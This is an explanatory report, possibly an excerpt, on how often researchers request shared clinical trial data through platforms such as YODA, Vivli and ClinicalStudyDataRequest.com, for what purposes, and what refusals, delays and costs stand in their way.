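# Independent access to clinical trial data: how much it is used, what it yields, and what this implies for access to AI models

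## What is independent access to trial data, and what was it meant to achieve?

A randomized controlled trial is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo or an older drug. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the treatment. Doctors and regulators rely heavily on such trials when they judge a medicine. For a long time, though, usually only the people who ran a trial and the regulators who decided whether to approve the drug saw the trial's records, while everyone else read the journal article.

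Independent access means that people who neither took part in a trial nor work for its sponsor can obtain its patient-level data. A US public funder has offered this access since 2000, and drug companies began to do so on a large scale in 2013. Researchers may leave available data unused, or use them heavily without ever checking the trial's own result.

Legislators and researchers are debating whether AI developers should have to open their models to outside study. They do not know how many outsiders would use that access or what they would find. There is a record, more than a decade long, of what happened when companies gave outside applicants access to closely held data from clinical trials.

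### From the patient's file to the published average

In an invented trial, 100 adults with migraine receive a new drug and another 100 receive a placebo, to find out how many in each group have at least halved their headache days after three months. The staff collect raw data in the form of headache diaries, blood tests and notes on side effects. They then transfer these data to standard forms, sort patients' words into coded categories, correct inconsistencies and calculate new variables, such as the change in headache days since the start. Finally, they lock the file so that nobody can alter it. *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015), a committee report from the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, calls this locked file the analyzable data set. The committee chose "analyzable" over "analyzed" because a very large part of such a file is never analyzed.

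Both the raw data and the locked file are individual participant data, which are the trial's records for each patient. The sponsor removes identifying details before sharing them. For the migraine trial, the analyzable data set would be a table with 200 rows, one per patient, and perhaps several hundred columns.

Producing that table takes a good deal of judgement. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* (Zarin and Tse, 2016) gives the example of a cancer trial that measures the change in tumour size after three months. Researchers have to choose the type of scan and the method for turning an image into a measurement. They also have to decide what to do about unreadable images, whether to count patients who stopped treatment early, and whether to report the average change or the share of patients whose tumour changed by more than a certain amount.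 An outsider with the locked table can change how the result is reported, but needs the scans to reconsider how the tumours were measured.

Sponsors mostly share the locked table. The Institute of Medicine concluded that sharing raw data would be too burdensome for most trials, and recommended sharing it only case by case, in response to reasonable requests. This limits which errors a check can find. If trial staff file a suicidal act under a milder heading, the table contains the error, and reviewers need the original forms to find it, as they did in the reanalysis of the antidepressant trial Study 329. The table is also hard to use on its own. A newcomer needs the protocol (the plan of the trial), the statistical analysis plan and preferably the computer code that produced the published results, and the Institute wanted sponsors to share all of these together.

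The other two documents that describe a trial contain mostly averages and totals. A journal article covers the main results in a few pages. A clinical study report is the sponsor's account of the trial's methods and results for regulators. It often runs to more than a thousand pages, according to the 2023 review *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing*. Its appendices may list individual patients' data, but the report is formatted for reading, so researchers cannot readily run new calculations on it.

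Journal articles leave out much of what the longer clinical study reports contain. In *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2013), Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, German assessors who had obtained the reports, compared the two for 101 industry-funded trials with 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of these outcomes, and the journal articles on 23%. Articles and public registry summaries together gave complete information on 39%. Part of the gap arises because only 65 of the 101 trials had a journal article. The reports are also old. About three quarters date from before 2005, and US law began to require summary results in a public registry only in 2007. Still, the comparison explains why campaigners asked for the study reports, which would show them everything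 a trial had measured, as well as the individual participant data, which would let them run analyses the sponsor had not.

### Where the data are, and how a request proceeds

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) has run a data repository since 2000. In 2008 it combined the repository with its store of blood and other samples to form BioLINCC, which now covers more than 180 studies, not all of them trials, according to NHLBI's *Biologic Specimen and Data Repository Information Coordinating Center (BioLINCC)*. Yale University launched the YODA Project (Yale University Open Data Access) in 2011. The project has handled data from the device maker Medtronic and, since 2014, from Johnson & Johnson. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline started ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com in 2013. It relaunched the site a year later with Roche, Novartis and Boehringer Ingelheim, as the site's co-founder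 recalled in the National Academies' *Reflections on Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2020). Project Data Sphere, which opened in 2014, specializes in cancer trials. Vivli, a non-profit organization, launched its platform in July 2018 for trials from companies, universities and charities.

A few sources let anyone who registers and accepts the terms download the files. Most company data are under controlled access, which means the platform releases them only to applicants who have an approved research proposal and accept conditions on the data's use. Vivli's procedure is a well-documented example. Its guide for applicants, Vivli (2026), lists twelve steps between submission and archive, and some work comes before the first step.

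The researcher first searches the catalogue, for example by disease or drug. If the trial is not listed, the researcher can ask the company to share the data, and the company decides at its discretion. The researcher then submits a proposal that lists every team member's name and qualifications, declares funding and conflicts of interest, states the hypothesis, and includes a statistical analysis plan and a publication plan. Vivli specifies on its request page that the team must include a qualified statistician.

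Each request then goes through three reviews, or two for some trials. Vivli's staff check that the form is complete, the company that owns the data judges whether it can meet the request, and an independent panel or scientific committee assesses the merits of the research. A team that changes its aims or analysis plan afterwards needs approval again, which can take another two to five months. On ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the panel can approve a proposal, decline it, or decline it with advice to resubmit, and applicants cannot appeal, according to the site's page *Review of Requests*.

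The applicant's institution then signs a data use agreement, a contract whose terms Vivli does not negotiate. Once the agreement is in force, the company anonymizes the records, if it has not already done so, and uploads them.

Depending on the trial, the team then either downloads the files or works on them in what Vivli (2023) calls a research environment, a closed cloud workspace with statistical software installed. Researchers can run any analysis there that their plan covers, but they cannot take out patients' records, and they must request permission before exporting results. Vivli's contract gives the team a year of access, which it can apply to extend a year at a time. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com also starts with twelve months in a secure system, though some of its sponsors, including GlaxoSmithKline, may send data directly to researchers they trust to keep the data secure (*Access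 to Data*).

A team using Vivli data must hand in its manuscript at least 30 days before submitting it to a journal, so that the companies can comment. The team doesn't have to follow their comments on the science, but the companies may ask it to remove confidential information. A team with nothing publishable must instead hand in a summary of its results. Vivli posts the summary, or the citation of the paper, beside the original analysis plan.

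Requiring a plan helps guard against chance findings. Someone who tests twenty unrelated hypotheses on data with no real effects should expect one "significant" result by luck at the usual 5% threshold. When the plan is public, readers can check whether the published finding was the one the team set out to test. But researchers must also decide what they are looking for before they see the data, which suits a well-defined question better than a vague suspicion.

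### Five uses of one trial

In the hypothetical migraine trial, 20 patients on the drug and five on placebo dropped out, and the company left them out of its analysis. Of those who remained, 48 of 80 on the drug (60%) and 38 of 95 on placebo (40%) halved their headache days. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred trials. The company concludes that the drug works.

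A reproduction repeats this analysis on the same data. An independent statistician leaves out the same 25 patients and checks whether the results are again 60% and 40%. A mismatch suggests an error in the code or a poorly described method. Coding errors can be serious. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a self-management programme for chronic lung disease in which a coding error had swapped the two groups, so the reported benefit was in fact a harm. The trial's own researchers found the error while using the data for another analysis, and they retracted their paper.

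Burgwinkel and colleagues also gave five teams of doctoral students the data from a German rectal cancer trial and asked them to reproduce its published results. Most teams reproduced the main finding, on how long patients survived free of disease. The teams had help from the original investigators. They needed some help because the data file contained German values and had no key to its variables, so the organizers had to write one.

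A robustness reanalysis keeps the data and the question but changes a defensible choice in the analysis. Suppose the statistician counts everyone who dropped out as not improved. The drug now helps 48 of 100 patients and the placebo 38 of 100. The gap has shrunk from twenty points to ten, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 15 trials out of 100. Neither calculation contains an error, and which one to believe depends on why those twenty patients left. If they left because of side effects, the second is closer to what a doctor needs to know. Reproduction and robustness tests both count as reanalysis, which means a new analysis of the trial's original question on the same data. A reanalysis contradicts the original conclusion when it implies a different judgement about whether, or for whom, the treatment should be used, so a change in the third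 decimal place doesn't count.

Replication means running the trial again with 200 new patients, so it needs no access to the old records. It is the only one of these tests that can show that a result was due to chance in who enrolled, because a reproduction uses the same patients' data and will repeat the chance result.

In a secondary analysis, researchers use the same data to answer a different question. For example, they might ask whether patients who slept badly at the start of the trial had more headaches three months later, whichever treatment they received. The answer could be valuable, but it would not test the company's claim about its drug.

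A pooled analysis combines the patient-level data of several trials. If only 12 of the 200 migraine patients are over 65, they are too few to show whether the drug works in older people, but ten similar trials would supply about 120. Pooling can also test the original claims, even if the researchers' application did not describe the project that way, as when they combine all the trials of a drug and find a smaller benefit than the articles reported.

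Terms for data use vary, which affects how to read the platforms' statistics. The Institute of Medicine counts reanalysis as a "secondary use" of data, along with pooled analyses and studies of new questions. A figure for secondary use therefore may or may not include reanalyses that check the original result.

### The two promises

Advocates of access made two promises. The first was that outsiders would check published results. The Institute of Medicine cited several prominent cases in which independent investigators reanalysed a trial's data and challenged its findings, and regulators then restricted the product or the sponsor withdrew it. It also described three publicly funded cancer trials that used gene-expression tests to assign patients to treatments. Outside statisticians doubted the tests, and the study team did not answer requests for its code. When the statisticians gained access,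 they found serious errors. The Institute's committee argued that earlier sharing could have spared patients harm.

The second aim was to make new discoveries from existing data. Trials are expensive and their participants accept risks, yet much of the data they collect goes unanalysed. Other researchers could use it to study subgroups, rare side effects or the course of a disease without recruiting anyone.

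Each promise needs different evidence. To show that access leads to checking, independent researchers would have to request data for that purpose, finish their reanalyses and publish them whether or not they confirm the original results. Some of those reanalyses would also have to change a judgement about treatment. The share that contradict the original would be a poor guide to how many trials are wrong, because people tend to recheck trials they already doubt. Estimating that number would require reanalysing a random sample of trials. Access might also work by deterrence, if trialists take more care because a stranger may one day examine their data. Request logs can't measure this effect. Testing for it would require comparing trials run by trialists who expected to share their data with similar trials run by those who did not.

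The number of papers is only a first measure of whether access leads to discoveries. Stronger evidence would be findings that nobody could have drawn from the published averages, and signs that someone then used those findings in a treatment guideline or in the design of a later trial.

When the Institute of Medicine made its recommendations in 2015, it acknowledged that nobody yet knew what benefits sharing would bring, and suggested that the parties meet again in three to five years to look at the evidence. *Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials* (Ohmann, Moher and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 98 studies and other sources on data sharing. Few of them tried to measure the effect of sharing on medicine, and those that did relied on indirect measures such as citation counts.

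## How often are shared trial datasets requested, and for what purpose?

A team led by Ann Marie Navar at the Duke Clinical Research Institute made an early count of how often people request shared trial data. The team examined three platforms: ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the YODA Project and SOAR (Supporting Open Access for Researchers), which handled Bristol Myers Squibb's trials. It covered the period from each platform's opening, the first in 2013, to the end of 2015. The team counted the trials available and used the analysis plans to classify the main aim of every proposal that had a signed data use agreement.

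The three platforms listed 3,255 trials. They had received 234 proposals, of which 177 had passed the first checks and 113 had led to signed agreements, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016). Researchers had requested 505 different trials, or 15.5% of those listed. The team worked from signed agreements, so the 505 may leave out trials requested only in unsuccessful or pending proposals.

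Researchers had requested a larger share of phase 3 trials than of other trials. Phase 3 trials are the large trials that companies usually run before applying for a drug's approval. They come after small phase 1 trials, which test safety and dose, and before phase 4 trials, which take place once the drug is on the market. Researchers had requested 356 phase 3 trials, 24.7% of those available, which implies that about 1,440 phase 3 trials and about 1,810 other trials were listed. They had requested 149 of the other trials, or 8%.

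The gap was wider still among trials on heart disease, diabetes and related conditions. *Availability and Use of Shared Data From Cardiometabolic Clinical Trials* (Vaduganathan, Nagarur and colleagues, 2018) counted 537 such trials on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com up to May 2017. Researchers had requested 79 of them (15%). They had requested 29% of the phase 3 and phase 4 trials, which means they had requested only 8 of the roughly 290 earlier ones. A large share of the unrequested trials were therefore small early ones, which can answer few of the questions outside researchers are likely to have, but most of the later trials had not been requested either.

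### Share of trials requested, and requests per trial

YODA's figures look like the opposite of Duke's. Ross (2024), the project's co-founder, reported in *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project* that researchers had requested 89.5% of its 459 trials at least once. Yet YODA had received only 385 requests in almost ten years, fewer than one per trial. The table compares these numbers with those of the two larger platforms, which come from *Metrics* (2024), a page on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, and from Vivli's own count.

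| Platform | Date | Trials listed | Requests received | Requests per 100 listed trials | Trials requested at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's three platforms | December 2015 | 3,255 | 234 | 7 | 15.5% |
| YODA | April 2024 | 459 | 385 | 84 | 89.5% |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | April 2024 | 3,072 | 757 | 25 | no figure |
| Vivli | October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 26 | unclear |

All the request counts are running totals, so the first row, which covers less than three years, will look low beside the others.

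The share of trials requested can be high even when requests are few, because one request may cover many trials. Suppose one team requests all 100 trials in a catalogue to pool their data, while fifty teams each request the same single trial from another catalogue of 100. Researchers have then requested 100% of the trials in the first catalogue and only 1% in the second, although the second has had fifty times as many applicants.

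*Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) describes an applicant who wanted all 123 trials then listed, to study how well trial participants represent patients in general. Preparing the data would have taken more than six months, so the applicant settled for the trials that were ready. If the original request had gone ahead, a single researcher would have brought the share of trials requested to 100%.

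Most requests are smaller. The median YODA request covers three trials, though a quarter cover eight or more. Among the heart and diabetes proposals that Vaduganathan and colleagues examined, the median was one trial and the largest request was for 45, which is more than half the total number of trials that anyone had requested (79). If all 45 were heart and diabetes trials, the share requested would have been 6 or 7% without that request, instead of 15%. Because one applicant can double this share, it is a poor measure of how many people want access. It is a better measure of how much of a catalogue has had any outside attention.

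The share of trials requested also depends on how a platform chooses which trials to list. Johnson & Johnson's agreement with YODA left out phase 1 drug trials. At first YODA listed only a selection of recent trials of widely used products, chosen because researchers were likely to want them. Ross and colleagues explain that it added other trials when researchers requested them and the company could supply them. Adding trials on request raises the share requested. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), by contrast, had listed 2,027 trials on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com by 2017, an estimated 77% of all it had run, whether or not anyone had shown an interest in them. The difference between 15.5% and 89.5% therefore reflects the companies' listing policies at least as much as researchers' demand.

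By September 2022, researchers had also used ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com to enquire about 1,791 studies that the site did not list, equal to more than half the number it listed. This total is the sum of the site's figures for each sponsor and may count some studies twice. Neither measure in the table includes these enquiries, which suggest that use of a catalogue is low partly because companies don't list some of the studies researchers want.

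The most heavily used collection belongs to a public funder, the NHLBI. Vaduganathan and colleagues note that its repository held about 100 trials and received more than 800 requests between 2000 and 2016. That is about eight requests per trial, compared with fewer than one at YODA and about one for every four trials at Vivli, although some of the NHLBI requests will have been for the observational studies it also holds. Demand was strongest for its larger and more recent trials of heart treatments and prevention. Few company catalogues have such a high share of large, well-known trials.

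The share of Vivli's trials that researchers have requested is hard to determine. The platform reports 5,566 "studies accessed", which means outside researchers have obtained 64% of the catalogue if each study is counted only once. If studies are counted again each time another team receives them, the share is lower, perhaps much lower. Either way, the total averages about five studies per signed agreement, so pooling is common on Vivli too.

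Vivli also reports 386,066 searches, or about 170 for every request. This ratio doesn't measure how many interested researchers gave up, because one person preparing a proposal may search dozens of times, and others may only want to know whether a trial exists.

### Growth at Vivli and decline at ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com

According to *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (Borfitz, 2022), Vivli had received about 621 requests by November 2022 and approved 342 of them, and it listed nearly 7,000 trials. By 1 October 2026 it had received 2,233 requests. The average rate rose from about 12 requests a month between Vivli's launch in July 2018 and November 2022 to about 35 a month after that. The number of trials listed grew by only about a quarter over the second period, so most of the increase in requests cannot be due to there being more trials to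 ask for.

Approvals rose almost as fast, from 342 to 1,054. Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) reports more than 800 in October 2025, a third more than a year before. It describes these as approvals "this year", but the number fits the later total only if it covers all years since the launch. If it does, Vivli approved roughly 200 proposals in the year to October 2025 and up to 250 in the year after.

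Some of this growth comes from requests that used to go elsewhere. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com had 13 participating companies in 2017. *ClinicalStudyDataRequest* (2023), a directory entry from April 2023, no longer lists seven of them (Boehringer Ingelheim, Daiichi Sankyo, Lilly, Roche, Sanofi, Takeda and UCB). At least three of these went to Vivli, since it named Lilly, Roche and Takeda among the members that would share their COVID-19 trials through its platform.

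ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com's largest loss was GSK, which had supplied 60% of its trials in 2017. GSK's *Our Commitment to Data Sharing* (2025) confirms that the company has directed all new requests to Vivli since 2023. The older platform stayed open, and several smaller companies joined it, including Chugai, Ono and Teva. Novartis still sets out its terms there on the page *Sponsor Specific Details*.

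The number of requests also rose and then fell. *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020), an article on the platform's own site, reports that requests rose from 85 in 2017 to 105 in 2019, and that the platform had received more than 560 since it began. The total was 757 in April 2024, so fewer than 50 requests a year arrived in the four years between. The platform's processing times for 2021 cover only 47 proposals, so the fall began before GSK left.

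Vivli received about 270 more requests a year in the second period than in the first, but some of these may be requests that would previously have gone elsewhere. Even if every request that ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com received in 2019 had moved to Vivli, those would account for less than two fifths of the increase. The rest could include requests that researchers once sent directly to companies, since the number of organizations contributing to Vivli rose from 44 in 2022 to 59 in 2026, but a good part of it is probably new demand.

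YODA has grown more slowly. It had received 73 proposals by June 2017, or about 27 a year since Johnson & Johnson's data became available. It then received about 46 a year until April 2024. By January 2026, it listed more than 500 trials, according to a Yale guide, *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026).

At these rates, the three platforms together receive about 500 requests a year, several times the 2015 level. That is still few for collections that span most areas of medicine and contain millions of patients' records. The number of people making requests is also modest. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com reported in 2020 that just over 800 researchers from 500 institutions had submitted proposals since 2014. The 30 heart and diabetes proposals came from 26 lead researchers, 25 of them in North America or Western Europe. More than half of the 26 worked in other fields, such as epidemiology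 and statistics. In the Duke count, 77 of the 113 projects had no direct funding.

### What applicants want the data for

Only 5 of Duke's 113 signed agreements (4.4%) were for projects meant to validate a trial's main result. Fifty were for secondary analyses of the treatment's effect, for example in a subgroup of patients, and 31 were for studies of the disease itself or of which patients respond to treatment. The rest included work on statistical methods. Navar said the team had not expected such variety (Proffitt, 2016, *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases*). Four of the projects studied how patients respond to placebos, for which the combined control groups of many trials provide an unusually large sample.

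Later counts found even fewer checks. The four available counts do not use the same denominator, though, and they overlap.

| Period | What the denominator counts | Requests to check a result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | Signed agreements on the three platforms in the Duke study | 5 of 113 | 4.4% |
| 2013 to May 2017 | Approved proposals for heart and diabetes trials on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | 1 of 30 | 3.3% |
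| To about 2021 | Approved requests on the same three platforms and Vivli | 4 of 586 | 0.7% |
| 2000 to 2016 | Requests to the NHLBI repository, in part | 2 of 172 | 1.2% |

The third row comes from a 2021 review of the platforms' public records, which covered 586 approved requests. About 78% were for secondary analyses or work on methods, and four were for reanalyses. Three of those four were among the 313 requests on ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, and one was among the 159 at YODA. There were none among Vivli's 84 or SOAR's 30.

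These two counts seem inconsistent. The 2021 survey covered all three platforms that the Duke team had examined and counted the approved requests they had listed up to then. It should have found at least the five validation projects from before 2016, but it found only four reanalyses in total. The two teams must have classified projects differently, unless a platform had removed some of its records. With numbers this small, one or two borderline projects can change the percentage considerably, so the table is not good evidence that interest in checking results fell from 4.4% to 0.7%. In both counts, fewer than one request in twenty was for a check.

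The NHLBI figure also needs care, because the 172 requests are only about a fifth of the more than 800 that the repository had received by 2016. Vivli's published breakdown of purposes doesn't help here because it covers only secondary analyses. Borfitz reports that 70% of these were for developing clinical tools and decision aids, 14% for designing future trials, 8% for training artificial intelligence algorithms and 4% for writing guidelines.

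The three counts from company platforms also leave out applicants who withdrew or were rejected. If people who wanted to check a result were more likely than others to withdraw or be rejected, the table understates interest in checking.

A project's stated purpose is an imperfect guide to what it can reveal. The 50 secondary analyses of treatment effects in the Duke count are close to the original question, so somewhere between 5 and 55 of the 113 projects could have produced evidence for or against an original claim. The lower figure is the right measure of how often outsiders deliberately check, but it probably understates how often access might reveal an error.

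Counting requests also gives a project that re-examines one trial the same weight as a project that re-examines twenty. Vaduganathan and colleagues found one reanalysis in their sample and could name the single trial it targeted, COPERNICUS, which tested the heart drug carvedilol. For the other counts, we cannot tell from the number of requests how many trials people set out to check, which is what matters for the first of the two promises.

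Some independent checks are commissioned, so they don't appear among the requests. For YODA's first task, in 2011, Medtronic had it recruit two independent teams to analyse the patient-level data from every trial, published or not, of rhBMP-2, a protein that surgeons use to make bone grow. YODA opened the data to other applicants only after the teams had finished, in 2013. Medtronic's product received two full independent examinations because somebody arranged and assigned the work. By contrast, the platforms in the Duke count together drew only five volunteers for such work in nearly three years, with more than 3,000 trials to choose from.

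Navar had expected more confirmatory work and thought there was so little because, as she told Proffitt, "Scientists aren't as interested in repeating someone else's work." She called for funding for validation studies and for journals to commit to publishing them whatever they find. Vaduganathan and colleagues likewise suspect that researchers see little chance of publishing a confirmation. When Navar spoke, only one of the five validation projects had been published, and it contradicted the original trial. She warned that if reanalyses that confirm a result stay unpublished, trials will appear to be contradicted more often than they are.

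## Does low use show weak demand or obstacles?

Researchers may request few trial datasets because few of them want the data, or because obtaining and using the data takes too much time and money. If demand is weak, a simpler procedure will attract few new applicants, but if obstacles are the cause, counts of requests understate how useful the data could be.

If low use reflects weak demand, most researchers who don't use shared data should say they don't need it, and use should stay low even where the files are easy to get. If it reflects obstacles, many applicants should give up partway, those who persist should report refusals and long waits, and use should rise sharply when a platform removes a step. Weak demand and obstacles can also act together, since an obstacle deters the people who have least to gain. A nine-month wait may well stop someone who merely wonders whether a published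 result is right, though it won't stop a team with a grant to pool ten trials.

### Where requests fail

Vivli had received 2,233 requests by October 2026. It reports that 1,054 were approved, 281 were denied and 865 were withdrawn by the researcher, or about three withdrawals for every denial. It also lists 228 as in progress and 104 with revisions requested.

These categories overlap, since they add up to 2,532, which is 299 more than the number of requests. One likely reason is that a request for several companies' trials can succeed with one company and fail with another. If every request belongs to at least one category, at most 299 of the withdrawn requests can also belong to another. The remaining withdrawn requests, at least 566 or a quarter of all requests, have no other recorded outcome.

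Vivli's figures don't include reasons for withdrawal, so it is unclear whether the withdrawals reflect obstacles or weak demand. Some applicants may have tired of waiting, or withdrawn because they expected a company to refuse. Others may have changed jobs, lost interest or submitted the same request twice. There are enough withdrawals that we would learn more by asking these applicants why they withdrew than by counting requests again.

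Few requests fail because of the contract. Vivli counts 1,099 signed data use agreements, 175 in process and 11 that fell through. Contracts do take time, partly because lawyers at the applicant's own university also have to approve the terms.

### Refusals and unavailable trials

Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* (2025) lists about 155 refusals by companies and other data owners. The most common reason, given in 27 cases, was that the request fell outside the owner's sharing policy. In 19 cases, the project competed with the owner's publication plans. In 14, the owner lacked the legal authority to share the data, and 10 of those involved Pfizer.

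Another 14 requests failed because they needed data that the trial had never collected. Applicants could not easily have avoided this. Wilson and Huser (2021), in *Discoverability of information on clinical trial data-sharing platforms*, sampled ten datasets on each of seven platforms in 2019. Before applying, visitors could download the data dictionary, which explains each variable, for all ten BioLINCC datasets but for none of those sampled at ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com or Vivli. On those two platforms, researchers had to write a detailed analysis plan before they could see a full list of what the trial had measured.

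Fourteen refusals cited a lack of scientific merit. Judging by their titles, four of these were for projects that would reanalyse trials or check their integrity. The four refusals covered three projects. Pfizer and Regeneron both refused the first, Regeneron refused the second, and the UK's Medical Research Council refused the third, called "Independent Integrity Checking of Clinical Trials". Checks are much more common among these refusals than among approved requests, so counts of approved requests understate the interest in checking, but not by much. Adding the three projects to the 2021 review's count would raise the share of checks only from 0.7% to about 1.2%.

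One of the refused projects went ahead with the data it could get. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, randomly sampled 62 of the main trials behind medicines that the EU had approved after favourable opinions in 2017 to 2019. A journal's reviewers had accepted the protocol in advance, which should have answered doubts about its merit. The team received patient-level data for 10 of the 62 trials (16%). For 13 of the other 52, the sponsor said an extension of the trial was still running, and for nine it cited confidentiality.

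In one case, Pfizer had bought the rights to a trial. Vivli told the team that Pfizer did not hold the data and referred them to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights to the data. After Vivli resolved the mix-up, Pfizer refused the request, citing insufficient scientific merit.

The same researchers had much more success with trials that companies had already listed on a platform. In a companion project, they requested data from 62 trials chosen at random from Vivli, YODA and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, and by 2022 they had agreement for 90%. A persistent team can therefore obtain data from most listed trials, even for a reanalysis. The larger obstacle comes earlier, when companies decide which trials to list, and it particularly affects recently approved drugs. A check on these drugs would be most useful while doctors are only beginning to prescribe them.

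Trialists are also less willing to share data for checks on their results than for other uses. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues cite, 97% were willing to share data for a pooled analysis and 73% for a reanalysis.

### Waiting for the data

For the ten trials that Siebert and colleagues did obtain, the median time from request to receipt was 253 days, and a quarter took longer than 469 days. They first asked for data from three of these trials in May 2020, before YODA had the data. YODA told them in March 2021 that the data had arrived, and they received the data that October, 17 months after their first request.

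Delay affects pooled analyses most, because a team may need data from twenty different owners. *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* (Ventresca, Schünemann and colleagues, 2020) describes a pooled analysis of the blood thinner heparin in cancer patients. Collecting and analysing the data took six and a half years, and individual datasets took between four months and four years to arrive. Every trialist or sponsor eventually answered, often after repeated emails and calls. The team blames the delays on poor communication, sponsors' repeated policy changes, and the range of legal, administrative and statistical skills the work required.

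Many teams finish with part of the data missing. *Exploring changes over time and characteristics associated with data retrieval* (Nevitt, Marson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 760 pooled analyses published between 1987 and 2015, all based on systematic searches for all the relevant studies. Only 188 (25%) had data on every eligible patient, and 324 (43%) had data on at least 80% of them. These percentages are somewhat too low, because a third of the papers did not report enough to calculate the share. Among the 503 papers that reported enough, 37% had data on every eligible patient and 64% had data on at least 80%.

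Nevitt and colleagues found no good evidence that data retrieval had improved over the years. Their colleagues in the Cochrane Epilepsy Group, who had been requesting data for two decades, obtained 83% of the data they sought up to 2005 but 65% between 2012 and 2015. When authors gave a specific reason for missing data, they most often said that they could not reach the investigators (104 analyses), that the investigators refused (74) or that the records had been lost or destroyed (65).

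Teams whose policy was to credit data providers as authors, individually or as a group, had about three times the odds of obtaining at least 80% of the data. This helps a pooled analysis, but the team gives up some independence because the original trialists become co-authors.

The review covers papers up to August 2015, too early for the company platforms to have made much difference, and it cannot include projects that researchers abandoned because they couldn't get the data. *Data retrieval and harmonisation for individual participant data meta-analysis* (2026) describes a more recent case that is no more encouraging. Researchers studying visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, sought data from 147 studies and obtained it from 31. Data from 27 of these were already on the researchers' own platform when the pooled analyses formally began, so they obtained data from four of the other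 120.

Nevitt's figures are evidence of demand as well as obstacles. Hundreds of teams wanted patient-level data enough to seek them study by study, and they published more pooled analyses each year. The platforms' request counts do not include most of this activity.

### Using the data

Data from different companies can be hard to combine even after everyone has agreed to share. Wilson and Huser found in 2019 that researchers could use data from ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and Vivli only inside each platform's own secure environment. Vivli has since allowed downloads of some trials. A team whose trials are in two closed environments cannot put all the patient data into one table. It can analyse each group separately and combine the results, but that works badly for rare side effects, where each group may contain only a few cases.

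Incomplete files cause further delay. Siebert and colleagues received a data dictionary for only seven of their ten trials, and for five they had to go back to the sponsor or platform for missing data. One company had deleted patients' body weight to protect their identity, although weight was a key secondary outcome of its trials. Burgwinkel and colleagues report that the five student teams that reproduced the German rectal cancer trial spent several hundred hours in total, though they expect experienced analysts to need less. The published link to the trial's protocol was dead, so the students found it by searching the web during the event.

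Many of these projects have little money. In the Duke count, 68% had no direct funding. Ross, Ritchie and colleagues, in *Data sharing through an NIH central database repository* (2016), surveyed the people who had received data from BioLINCC, the NHLBI's repository, between 2007 and 2014, and 195 of the 536 replied. Of those who replied, 43% had mainly funded their projects themselves. But a lack of money also leads people to use shared data, since 39% had come to BioLINCC partly because they could not afford to collect their own.

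Half of the respondents had finished their projects. Of the 97 who had not, most were still analysing or writing, while 27 said they were too busy and 13 mentioned a lack of funding. The data were rarely the problem, as 90% found them suitable. These answers probably make the experience look better than it was, because people who had struggled may have been less likely to reply. The survey also left out everyone the application process had put off.

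Waithira, Mukaka and colleagues (2024), in *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research*, reached some of those people through a survey of 643 researchers and data professionals, most of them working in low- and middle-income countries. Of the 643, 348 had used other people's data. The table gives the share of these users who said each problem had a moderate or high impact on an analysis they had planned.

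| Problem | Moderate or high impact |
|---|---|
| Difficulty finding relevant data | 48% |
| Needed variables not collected | 43% |
| Many missing values | 43% |
| Unclear process for getting access | 39% |
| Excessive bureaucracy | 37% |
| Slow or no response from the provider | 35% |
| Difficulty understanding the data | 34% |
| Access denied | 27% |
| Lack of resources to use the data | 24% |

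The respondents had used observational studies more often than trials, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the trial platforms. Still, more of them reported trouble finding suitable data than being refused it outright, and better catalogues would cost less than new rules.

### A contest with few formal changes

In late 2016, the *New England Journal of Medicine* invited anyone to analyse the data from SPRINT, a trial that compared an intensive blood pressure target with the standard one in 9,361 people. Harvard Medical School's *SPRINT Data Analysis Challenge Now Open* described the goal as "a novel finding that advances medical science". Teams first had to answer a set question by reanalysing the data, and those that passed competed for prizes. Cardiovascular Business reported a first prize of $5,000.

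The contest drew a far greater response than the platforms had. Dale Lehman, an entrant, wrote on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (Gelman, 2018) that 279 teams entered and 143 completed it. The qualifying teams came from 107 institutions in 26 countries, according to Boston University's *MED Students Place Second in NEJM Major International Data Challenge*. Teams had just over three months, while the three platforms in the Duke count together drew fewer than 279 proposals in nearly three years.

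Most of the paperwork stayed in place, so the contest does not prove that researchers will come once the obstacles are removed. Entrants needed approval from an ethics board and the signature of an official at their institution. A team of seven second-year medical students at Boston University, working without a supervisor, did not get permission to use the data until the end of December, and the deadline was in mid-February. Lehman asked for data the trial had collected on whether patients had taken their medication, and says the organizers refused because the original article had not used them. He called himself "a sore loser", so his account may be harsh, but the students' experience of the paperwork supports it.

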